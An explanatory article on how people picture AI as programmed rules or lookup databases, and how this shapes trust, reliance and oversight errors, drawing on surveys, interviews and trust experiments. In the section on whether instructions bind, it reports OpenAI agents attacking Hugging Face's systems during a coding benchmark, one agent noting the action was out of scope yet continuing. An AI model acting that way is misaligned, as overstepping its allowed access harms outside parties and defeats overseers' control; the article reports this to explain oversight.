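# How people's mental models of AI as programmed rules shape their oversight and trust errors

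## What it means to picture AI as programmed rules

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves and why, which the person uses to predict and control it. One common mental model of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from ordinary computer programs. This rule-based mental model is the belief that an AI system carries out behaviour its programmers wrote out in advance. When people apply it to chatbots, they often hold a lookup belief, which is that the chatbot fetches stored or prewritten answers. The main rival to the rule-based model is the human-like mental model, the belief that an AI system knows, intends and errs much as a person does.

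Some AI systems follow hand-written rules, and for decades many did. Most current ones are learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts on data, and only partly from hand-written instructions. A user, manager or lawmaker who expects a learned system to behave like a written program may check the wrong things, trust the wrong answers, or demand repairs that nobody can make. It is unclear how often this happens, and few studies have experimentally manipulated people's belief that AI follows programmed rules.

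Computing researchers took the idea of a mental model from cognitive psychology. According to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps a user interpret, predict and mentally simulate a system, and recognise its limits. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) distinguishes functional knowledge, which covers what a system is for and how to use it, from structural knowledge, which covers how and why it works inside. Many good drivers, for example, have functional knowledge of their cars but almost no structural knowledge. The paper also cites the design researcher Donald Norman's observation that mental models tend to be incomplete and unstable, to mix up different parts of a system, and to favour simple rules.

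Researchers also measure these mental models in very different ways. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) lists interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests and free drawing among the methods in use. Each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, so two studies of "mental models of AI" may have measured different things.

### One spam filter, built two ways

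Junk mail filters show the contrast between written rules and learning on a small scale. The programmer Paul Graham built both kinds in turn and explains each in *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002).

Graham spent about six months writing rules to filter spam. One such rule might treat any message containing the word "click" as spam. In his collection, that test alone caught 79.7% of the spam and wrongly caught 1.2% of the legitimate mail. If a friend writes "click on the photo" and the message vanishes, a single line of code explains why. The programmer can find that line and delete it or narrow it to unknown senders, and the friend's next message will arrive.

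Graham's second filter started from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. The program counted how often each word occurred in each pile and turned the counts into a weight, the probability that a message containing the word is spam:

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Here b and g are the word's counts in spam and in legitimate mail, and B and G are the numbers of messages in the two piles. Graham doubled g to protect legitimate mail, and he kept every weight between 0.01 and 0.99. For a new message the program takes the fifteen words whose weights lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

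P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅ + (1−p₁) × (1−p₂) × … × (1−p₁₅))

The filter marks a message as spam if P exceeds 0.9. In one of Graham's examples, "madam" has a weight of 0.99, which would be enough by itself to mark a message as spam. "Shortest" has a weight of 0.047 because it appears mostly in legitimate mail. Together they give about 0.83, so a message with only those two words would get through.

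The actual message had fifteen such words and scored 0.9027, just above the threshold. The verdict was right, but partly by luck. Graham calls the word "enter" a genuine miss because it counted as suspicious for being common in unsubscribe instructions, but this message used it innocently. Without "enter", and with the other fourteen weights unchanged, the score falls to about 0.49.

Another spam message did get through. By chance it was full of words from Graham's own correspondence: "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", since he wrote about programming languages, and "morris", the name of a friend. Each had a weight of 0.01. Together they outweighed "guarantee", "cgi" and "prices", all above 0.93, and the formula puts the chance of spam at less than one in a trillion. The error came from combining weights calculated from thousands of messages that happened to be Graham's, not from a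 mistake in any line of the program. He could mark the message as spam and recalculate the weights, but that would also change the weight of "python" in all his future mail.

Graham still set much of the learned filter by hand, including the fifteen-word limit, the 0.9 threshold, the doubling, and the weight of 0.4 for words the program has never met. He settled several of these by trial and error. The filter is also small enough that anyone can print the fifteen weights and see why a message failed. Language models also have parts that people wrote or set by hand, but they are mostly not readable in this way.

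### How a language model is made and run

A language model is the learned system at the centre of a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building such a model. Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, then remove duplicates and some harmful material.

Next, in pre-training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make that token more probable next time. It repeats this across the whole collection for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is an approximation of how likely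 each continuation is, given the text so far, and "not a table of canned completions" (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*).

After pre-training alone, a model can continue text but is a poor assistant. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on sample requests paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin considers it a misconception that fine-tuning adds a detachable filter over a neutral core.

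Given "The capital of Australia is", a finished model might assign a probability of 0.93 to "Canberra", 0.04 to "Sydney" and the remainder to thousands of other tokens. The surrounding program samples one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. If it picks "Sydney", there is no false table entry to correct. Nobody can list the responsible weights the way Graham listed his fifteen words either, because a large model has billions of them and single weights rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every leading laboratory now has a team working out what its own AI is doing.

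### The model and the product around it

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* warns that users may confuse the two, which makes it harder to form an accurate picture of either.

Lin, a psychologist, explains products built on language models using four distinctions. The most useful one here is between the trained model and the product that developers deploy. Developers add a system prompt (standing written instructions that the model receives before the user's message), filters on inputs and outputs, search tools, and connections to other programs. Much of this is ordinary code, which the rule-based mental model describes correctly. These additions can matter as much as the language model. Lin cites GeneGPT,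 which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Lin also separates the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample. Each answer is one sample, and a different prompt or temperature may produce something else. Lin then distinguishes between information in the weights, in the text the model is currently processing, and in outside stores such as user profiles. A chatbot that greets a returning customer by name has usually received the name from a stored profile, not through a change to its weights. The last distinction, between competence at tasks and agency, addresses the mental model of AI as human-like. Lin argues for this scheme but does not test whether people who learn it oversee AI any better.

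Once we separate the AI product from the underlying model, the rule-based mental model consists of four expectations: somebody wrote the AI's behaviour, the same input gives the same output, the AI has to follow instructions, and a fault can be found and fixed. Some of these can be true even if others are false.

### Somebody wrote the behaviour

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that nobody programmed into ChatGPT. After the company released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, usually in metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style had given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, a pattern OpenAI found in 76.2%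 of the datasets it audited. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where that reward had never applied.

People were still involved at every step. Someone wrote the Nerdy system prompt, which called for "playful use of language", and someone designed the reward. These choices caused the goblins, though nobody intended them. Refusals fit the rule-based picture better, because developers train for them on purpose, and in some products a refusal is a written rule. Lin describes the official app of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in which filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Other parts of the censorship are in the model's weights. A user who complains that the app "was programmed" to avoid the subject is literally right about the filters, but the description fits the weights only loosely.

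The lookup belief is also partly true. Models can reproduce famous or boilerplate passages word for word, and a chatbot with a search tool fetches pages. Lin argues that most output recombines patterns from many sources, so whether a given passage is a copy has to be checked case by case.

### The same input gives the same output

A chatbot asked the same question twice will usually word its answers differently, because sampling involves chance. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token and chance should play no part. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued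 with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is ordinary rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 on a computer, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text diverges from there. After the researchers rewrote the relevant routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fixed order took 42 seconds, compared with the usual 26.

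So the expectation of repeatable answers is wrong for nearly all products as companies run them, though an operator who accepts slower answers can make it true. Even then, repeatability is less useful than a tester might hope. Someone who reads the "click" rule can tell which changes to a message will alter the verdict. Nobody can tell this by reading a language model, and a reworded question is a new input, so the substance of the answer may change.

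### Instructions bind

A system prompt enters the model as text ahead of the user's message and, like all the other text in front of the model, shifts the probabilities of what comes next. It is not executed the way a computer executes a line of code. Fine-tuning makes compliance likely, often very likely, but does not install a mechanism that enforces the instruction.

Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents (models set up to carry out tasks on their own) attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, while working on a coding benchmark. In reasoning that investigators later read, one agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but also that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. It concluded that it should continue, and did, even though it had stated the limit itself.

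Sanchez and colleagues give a less obvious example. Programmers list private files in a file called .gitignore, and version-control software leaves those files out of the project's shared record. Someone who assumes the list also stops an AI coding agent from reading those files may unknowingly send confidential data to another company.

Hand-written limits can hold when they are in the code around the model. If that code never gives the model a password, no prompt can make the model reveal it. An overseer therefore needs to know whether "the assistant cannot do that" describes a permission in code or a sentence in a prompt, but a product's interface seldom shows which.

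### A fault can be found and fixed

OpenAI found the source of the goblins. Its researchers compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and one reward stood out. They removed that reward and filtered the words from the training data. This counts against the claim that faults in learned systems can never be traced.

The repair was still nothing like editing a line of code. OpenAI noticed the pattern in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality the following March. By the time it had identified the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and that model had the habit too. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction against mentioning goblins, and it published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back. The tendency was still in the weights. This fault was also easy to find, because a search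 for one word turns up every instance, while a tendency to give bad legal advice has no such marker. Even after retraining, developers know only that the fault has not reappeared on the prompts they tried, so they have to test a repair statistically.

Ordinary bugs in the surrounding code remain ordinary bugs, and engineers patch them in the ordinary way.

### The dispute over calling AI software

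Essayists have argued that the word "software" itself creates the wrong expectations. *AI Is Not Software* (Manheim, 2024), written for a general audience, describes software as instructions that people write and that determine how it fails. Programmers specify in advance what each part should do and test whether it does so. Developers of generative AI instead choose a structure and some data, and an algorithm "grows" a model from them, a huge set of numbers that no human has chosen or even seen. There is no full specification to test against. Manheim compares the model to a wedding photograph, which software stores and edits but which is not itself software. Manheim also says that when the result disappoints, developers train the model further or change the prompt, and leave the original data and algorithm alone. The goblin case shows that this claim is too strong, since OpenAI changed both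 the data and the reward.

One reader of the essay objected that the weights are data but a program still has to run them, and concluded that some intuitions about software do not hold for all software. Another, from an engineering standpoint, pointed to the outer program in a self-driving car, which can take control from the learned part and apply the brakes when the situation looks unfamiliar. That outer program is fully software, and safety may depend on it. Manheim answered that engineers can analyse such systems, but should treat the learned part as a different kind of thing with its own ways of failing. A third reader suggested that AI is software roughly as a human being is chemistry, which is true but seldom the useful level of explanation. The *International AI Safety Report* calls these systems "software programmes" that learn from data. The label matters very little once the four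 expectations are stated, because each can be checked against a particular component.

Manheim's essay has no measurements of whether the public holds these views. Another essay, *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, claims that the general public thinks a human deliberately implemented everything ChatGPT can do. Its author admits to having no hard data and relies on conversations and online comments, such as the frequent phrase "it's been programmed to". That phrase is weak evidence, since people may use "programmed" loosely enough to cover training.

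The most interesting objection in the replies is that the essay assumes people have a far more detailed picture of software than they do. One commenter observed that many users don't know what a file is, let alone a program that follows exact instructions. A software developer added that commercial products change from week to week as companies experiment on their users, so to most people software already seems to break at random. If these commenters are right, many people lack the rule-based mental model because they have no model of programs at all, a claim some surveys have tested.

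### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is acting on its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that the two do not always go together. For example, a clerk may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual chance of being right in the case at hand. The idea comes from research on industrial automation, where operators had to decide when to depend on a machine. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds the condition that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. Someone who trusts a good system because of its pleasant voice doesn't meet this condition, even though the trust is warranted. *Exploring Trust Calibration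 in XAI* (2026) ties calibration to the conditions users encounter rather than to their overall level of trust.

Suppose a system is right on 99% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones, and nine in ten cases are routine. It is right about 94% of the time, and so is someone who accepts all its answers. That person will look like a sensible user but catch none of the errors. Raees and Papangelis call this mere compliance. They searched for experiments that objectively measured whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and only 22 papers out of 729 search results qualified. Many other studies count how often people agree with the AI, which cannot separate good judgement from habit.

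The four expectations suggest ways that people could come to trust AI too much or too little. Someone who expects identical behaviour every time may treat one successful trial as proof that the system works and rely on it too much. After a single mistake, the same person may decide the program is broken and reject its good answers, or may hear that the company has "fixed the bug" and trust it again too soon.

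## What people believe about how AI works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt, and gave them four answers to choose from. The most popular, with 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database", and 21% picked a script of prewritten responses. Another 28% picked guessing the next words from learned patterns, which is the closest to the truth, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. The education researcher Punya Mishra calculated these shares from the full dataset Searchlight released, in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

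The database and script answers are both forms of the lookup belief, and together they add up to 66%. This may not refute the commenters who thought most people have no mental model of programs at all, because people can choose an answer without ever having wondered how a chatbot works, and 42% of the sample had never used one.

Using chatbots did not seem to help people understand how they work. Among regular users, 27% picked word prediction and 44% picked the database. Mishra gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample. If the regular users are the 30% of respondents who use chatbots at least sometimes, their margin is nearly six points, so these figures don't show that their beliefs differ from everyone else's. This isn't very surprising, because daily use builds functional knowledge, such as which requests work well, and a chatbot that looked up its answers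 would feel much the same to use.

### Who people think wrote the rules

The database answer measures the rule-based mental model only loosely, because someone who picks it may picture a huge index of pages written by strangers, not by anyone at the company. Another question in the same survey, about how AI systems learn to write, measures it more closely. The most accurate answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text, was picked by 39%. Another 33% picked "programmers wrote down rules for how to write", and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Mishra does not explain the missing 5%.

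That 33% is the closest we have to a direct count of people with the rule-based mental model. Including those who think the answers were typed in, 56% believe that people wrote either the rules or the answers. The belief about typed-in answers is partly right, because people do write some of the sample responses used for fine-tuning, but the chatbot does not reply by looking up those responses.

At least 11% of the sample knew that AI learns from text but gave a wrong account of how it answers, since 39% were right about training and only 28% were right about replies. Most of them presumably imagine that the system reads everything, stores it and searches it later. That picture is coherent, because search engines do index the web in advance, and it allows someone to accept that AI "learns from data" and still believe that it looks up its answers.

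College graduates and frequent users did better on the training question, and the youngest adults did best. Older people leaned towards the view that AI follows rules written by programmers. It is unclear why frequent users did better on the question about training but not on the one about replies.

### How much the 45% can bear

The four shares for the reply question add up to 100%, with no share for people who did not know. Many people choose "not sure" when pollsters offer it. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2026 what "LLM" stands for, 48% said they were not sure, and 34% correctly chose "large language model". Even among daily AI users, only 41% got it right. The question tested whether people knew an abbreviation, not how AI works, but they are unlikely to be much surer about how it works.

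Some of the Searchlight respondents may have guessed. If they spread their guesses evenly over the four answers, they made up at most 24% of the sample, because the least popular answer got 6%. Removing those guesses leaves 39 points for the database, 22 for word prediction and 15 for the script, so the database would still be the most common belief by a wide margin. However, real guessers probably favor whatever sounds most like a computer, which would inflate the database's share in a way that no calculation can remove.

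The wording of the correct answer may also have put people off. A respondent who knew roughly how language models work might have hesitated over "guessing", an unflattering word for something that is usually right. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a similar quiz question with different options. Participants chose between repeatedly predicting the next most likely word, copying text, using search engines, and "following a complex set of strict rules". The researchers gave this quiz only to people who had just received an explanation of the mechanism, so the results don't show what the public believes. But the "strict rules" option, which Searchlight left out, would suit someone who thinks programmers wrote rules for composing new sentences. In the Searchlight survey, that person would have to choose the database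 or the script, and neither is what they believe.

A more serious problem is that many AI products now do look things up. *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, from Pew Research Center, reports that 65% of US adults at least sometimes see AI-written summaries when they search the web, and 45% see them often or extremely often. For someone who mostly encounters AI in these summaries, "looking up" fairly describes half of what happens. The product fetches pages, and then a language model writes new text based on them. The Searchlight answer is wrong about the "exact answer", because the sentence on the screen usually did not exist before the user asked for it. Asking people only whether the words existed beforehand would separate the lookup belief from an accurate description of a chatbot with a search tool. Some of the people who gave the Searchlight answer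 are half right, but it is not known how many.

### What users say in interviews

Interviews don't limit people to ready-made answers. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Jia and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users in 2023, nearly all of them ChatGPT users, and asked them to draw what happens between a question and its answer. The researchers could place 18 of them in one of three groups.

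Four people saw ChatGPT as magic. One drew a message going into the system and an answer coming out, and said of what happens in between, "I never thought about that before." These four are the best evidence that some people have no picture at all of how AI works. Two of them had technical backgrounds, so the gap is not confined to laypeople.

Eight participants saw it as a "super searcher". One described it as breaking the input into keywords, searching a database, and then trying to combine the results. Participants in this group often expected hand-written rules or human staff to play some part. One imagined rules that match keywords to databases drawn from the internet, which combines the rule-based mental model with the belief that AI looks up its answers.

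The remaining six participants described a trained model that produces one word after another by probability, a view that Zhang and colleagues call the "stochastic parrot". All six were among the nine participants with technical backgrounds. The other three were in the other groups, as were all ten participants without technical backgrounds.

A more recent study found the lookup belief in a larger share of its participants. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Eight compared chatbots to search engines that gather and rephrase material from the internet, and four said the systems search their own databases. One participant thought the chatbot would pick out "birth control" and "USA" from her question and check them against many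 websites. Another had opened a panel that showed the Python code the chatbot was running. Seeing a real program there could strengthen the idea that the whole chatbot is a program of the same kind.

Twelve out of 18 is two thirds, the same as in the Searchlight survey, but with so few people the match means little. The interviews are useful because people came up with the lookup belief without choosing it from a list. However, both studies were about privacy, and an hour of questions about where their data goes could have prompted people to think of databases.

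The interviews also give a first hint of how these beliefs affect people's expectations. Some of Zhang's participants thought that ChatGPT uses ratings from users to decide which earlier answers to repeat when someone asks a similar question. Models can memorise text from their training data and repeat it to strangers, but these participants found that hard to imagine. One of them could not see how the zip code in her prompt could affect anyone else's answer. Another woman assumed that users' conversations go into ChatGPT's knowledge base, so she expected them to influence later answers. Both women held the lookup belief, but their expectations differed because they had different ideas of what is in the database. Knowing that someone holds the lookup belief therefore does not tell us how careful they will be.

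### How students explain errors

Researchers can also learn how people think AI works by asking them why it goes wrong. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university three open questions. The last was why language models hallucinate, or produce fluent statements that are false or invented. Of the 52 who answered it, nine said they were unsure.

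Most of the explanations were about how AI generates text, and over 40% of those mentioned probability or prediction. But some students who were about to graduate in computer engineering thought that a model checks its dataset "for the closest piece of data" and answers from that. One student blamed ordinary bugs, saying that users are communicating with an algorithm and "these codes may have some errors".

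It is hard to say how many of them held the lookup belief, because Shoufan and Esmaeil write of "many" such students in their abstract and "some" in their results, and give no count. They also suggest that the belief may lie behind the common explanation that hallucinations come from gaps in the training data, but that inference seems hasty. One student wrote that models lacking data on a topic "try to fill in the gaps by guessing", which fits word prediction at least as well as a failed search. Models do tend to be less reliable on topics that their training data barely covers, and the explanation becomes a mistake when students conclude that complete data would end hallucination. Some of the good answers may also have come from a search, which would make the students look better informed than they were. They answered online under their own names and could look things up first, and one mentioned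 "doing some research".

Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a 2025 study by Dangol and colleagues in which children had begun by early adolescence to describe AI as something that finds patterns in data. So a teenager may understand AI better than some engineering students. This finding gives little indication of how many children think somebody programmed the answers.

The Searchlight questions are about where the behaviour comes from. They do not cover other parts of the rule-based mental model, namely the expectations that the same input gives the same output, that the AI must follow instructions, and that a fault can be found and fixed. Individual remarks touch on each of these. The student who blamed errors in the code was thinking of a fault that someone could fix. Another student said that if an answer changes each time, the model is usually "guessing rather than recalling accurate knowledge",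 which treats a repeated answer as a sign of stored fact. One of the people interviewed by Kaleva and colleagues imagined that she could delete her data by typing "Delete" into the chat, though she doubted that it would work. These single remarks cannot show how common the expectations are.

### Knowing that AI makes things up

Mishra argues that people who think AI looks up verified facts are likely to trust it too much. They may also be unaware that chatbots invent answers, though estimates of how many people know this depend heavily on how researchers ask.

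In the Searchlight survey, 51% picked the right meaning of "hallucination". Another 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed the system. People who use chatbots did slightly worse than people who don't (49% against 52%). Mishra concludes that half the public does not know AI can make things up, but the question tested vocabulary. A person may have caught a chatbot inventing a book title without knowing the technical term for it.

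For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios, such as asking Waso for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Half read only the situation and wrote down what could go wrong. Hallucination came up in 26.7% of their responses, and output that was poor in some other way in 27.8%. Earlier in the survey, when all participants explained their opinion of what generative AI can do, only 15.3% of responses mentioned hallucination. One participant called AI "non biased and fact based".

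In the interviews by Kaleva and colleagues, 14 of 18 participants acknowledged the risk of wrong or invented health information. So the share of people who show that they know about false answers ranges from about 15% to nearly 80%. Part of the gap comes from the samples. In the Waso survey, 93% of participants used generative AI and 85% had used ChatGPT, while Li and colleagues cite a national figure of 34%. But the 15.3% and the 26.7% come from the same survey, so the difference between them must come mostly from the question. People mention hallucination more often when someone asks them about failures, so those who leave it out of a short answer about trivia questions or parking tickets may still know about it.

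We also can't infer much about how people think chatbots work from whether they know that chatbots make errors. Most of Kaleva's participants held some form of the lookup belief, and most of them also knew that chatbots can be wrong. These beliefs are compatible, because a search can turn up a bad source. Five participants worried that the answers might draw on blogs, the chatbot's programmers or the "dark web". They expect errors to come from unreliable sources, so a sentence that appears in no source would be harder for them to anticipate. This may or may not change which answers they check.

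### AI as a kind of person

The lookup belief is much less common in the largest collection of people's own descriptions of AI. For *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Americans completed the sentence "AI is like ..." and gave a reason. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month on the survey platform Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. They grouped these into 20 types, first with software and then by hand.

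Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives made up 10% of the metaphors, and brains another 10%. Search engines made up 9% and libraries or encyclopedias 5%, so about 14% of people compared AI to something used to look up information. Computers made up 7%, though one person in that group wrote of "a computer actively thinking". Brains, assistants, children, teachers and friends together made up 27%.

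The gap between 14% here and 66% in the Searchlight survey may partly reflect the metaphor study's earlier date, but the task probably matters more. Participants were asked for the best metaphor for how AI works and told that accuracy was not the point. Many described what AI is like to deal with. The 4% who compared it to a genie or a fortune-teller were presumably not proposing a mechanism. Any of them might have ticked "database" if asked, as might people who chose a tool or an assistant.

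Cheng and colleagues also tracked how human-like the metaphors were. Their program put each metaphor to a language model and compared the probability of a human pronoun with that of "it":

A = log( (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) )

A metaphor counts as human-like if A is above zero. "AI is a teacher" counts because "he is a teacher" is a far more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34% over the study. People compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants more often, and to computers and search engines less often.

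This is good evidence that people describe AI in more human terms than they used to. It is weaker evidence about what they believe, because the score measures how human the wording makes AI sound, and a human-sounding metaphor can describe any mechanism. One participant compared AI to a librarian who can recite facts about any book in the library. That metaphor may well score as human-like, but it describes a system that only looks things up. Another wrote that AI is as if Google "pretended to be a human" and gave back its top answers. Nonhuman metaphors can also describe learning. About 2% of participants compared AI to an animal, and one of them described showing a dog a trick and rewarding it for doing well, which describes reinforcement learning better than most of the computer metaphors do.

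The first AI technology people think of is an even poorer guide to how they believe AI works. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Pew asked 5,119 US adults to name the first one that came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 3% named search engines. Someone who thinks of the Terminator first may still believe that ChatGPT looks up its answers. This question does have one advantage over Pew's question about awareness of AI, which until 2026 opened by telling respondents that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do" (Pew Research Center, 2026). That wording makes the earlier question a poor way to introduce a survey of whether people think AI learns.

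More direct signs of the human-like mental model come from how people treat chatbots. Ten of the 18 people interviewed by Kaleva and colleagues valued the chatbot's compassionate, nonjudgmental or private manner. One said "she'll have compassion for what you say", though the pronoun may be only a habit of speech. Four complained that the chatbot was impersonal or otherwise lacked human connection. Six of Zhang's participants used ChatGPT as something like a friend or therapist. Errors can also bring out the human-like model. Rapp and colleagues (2025), cited by Shoufan and Esmaeil, found that novices often took nonsensical replies as a sign that the system was acting independently, and found this unsettling. People with a rule-based mental model would more likely have suspected a bug.

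### Several pictures in one head

The evidence suggests that people do not divide neatly into those with a rule-based mental model and those with a human-like one, which makes it harder for researchers to sort them and compare how they behave. Zhang's six users who treated ChatGPT as a friend or therapist came from all three groups: three from the magic group, two from the super searcher group, and one who knew that the model produces words by probability. Older respondents in the Searchlight survey were more likely to say that programmers wrote the rules, and older participants in the metaphor study were more likely to describe AI in human terms. These were different samples, so the findings do not prove that the same people do both, but we would not expect both patterns if holding one model simply ruled out the other.

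The clearest case is a man in his late forties or early fifties whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed. He used Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft built into its search engine. When asked how it produces answers, he described a search and assumed that people were involved somewhere in the process. The search part was largely right for Bing Chat. He had also told the chatbot about his brother, who had died, and it had kept asking for more memories. "He wanted to know everything," the man said of the chatbot. An interviewer would have recorded a human-like mental model after asking only about that conversation, but a belief that the chatbot looks up its answers after asking only for a drawing.

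## Trust before and after a visible error

People who think an AI system follows written rules expect it to be consistent, so they have a reason to trust it a lot at first. They also have a reason to lose that trust after one mistake, because a faulty program stays faulty until someone repairs it. A human adviser who makes the same mistake may only have been tired, and can learn from it. People who think of AI this way should therefore lose more trust in the AI system than in the adviser after seeing the same error.

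This reasoning is sound for a pocket calculator, because one that gives 54 for 7 × 8 today will do so again tomorrow. In forecasting, though, a single miss is poor evidence of a defect, because the available facts don't settle the outcome and even the best possible forecaster often misses. Most experiments on trust after errors use forecasting tasks. Few measure whether participants think somebody wrote the machine's rules, so they test the later steps of the mechanism better than the belief at its start.

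### The expectation of perfect automation

The idea that people expect machines to be perfect comes from research on automated aids. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that operators often underuse such aids and at other times rely on them too much. The group also ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task, comparing reliance on automated aids with reliance on other people. The students said they favoured the automated aids, but during the task they were more likely to underuse an automated aid than a human one, and they tended to rely on themselves.

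Dzindolet and her colleagues explained the gap with a "perfect automation" schema, meaning that people expect automation to perform perfectly and distrust it once they see it err. On this account, the students gave good ratings because they expected a lot, and they neglected the aid because its errors disappointed them. But the researchers assumed this expectation to explain the gap, and other explanations are possible. For example, the students may have rated what such aids can do in general and then responded to the particular aid they were using.

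Expecting a machine to be perfect is also different from believing that it follows programmed rules. Someone may expect perfection because the machine never gets tired or because the manufacturer tested it, without having any view on who wrote its behaviour.

### Betting against the better forecaster

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested the effect of visible errors with money at stake. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how that person had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and career success. The researchers had also built a statistical model from data on past students, and it made forecasts from the same facts.

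The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another made 15 forecasts themselves with the same feedback, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

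The later studies changed the payment rule, used a different task (ranking US states by their number of airline passengers), or had people choose between the model and another participant. Samples ranged from 206 to 1,036 people. Human errors were larger than the model's in every study, by 15–29% on the student task and 90–97% on the airline task.

In all four studies that varied what people had watched, those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Among people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

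The confidence ratings fit both parts of the proposed mechanism. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. People who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Those who had seen only their own forecasts rated themselves at 2.47, a smaller drop that could be due to chance. In each of the other studies that included a group with no experience, that group also had more confidence in the model than in the human, and people who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it.

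There is less support for the idea that people expected perfection. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. The actual number was six, so they were far too optimistic, but they still expected 20 errors. Participants also continued to think the model more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast after they had seen it make mistakes. Among people in the airline study who thought this, 55% of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not, which suggests that something other than a disappointed expectation of perfection was putting them off.

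Part of people's reluctance to use the model came from confidence in their own forecasts. In the second study, some participants earned a dollar for any forecast within 20 percentiles, rather than within five. They were less likely to bet on the model than the other groups were. They were about as confident in the model as everyone else, but more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 compared with 2.67).

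### More accurate beliefs and worse bets

In the first study, people who had watched the model make errors estimated its accuracy better than those who hadn't. Participants who had watched neither forecaster guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. Those who had watched only the model guessed 28%, and those who had watched both forecasters guessed 37%. The true figure was about 18%, since betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average out of a possible $10.

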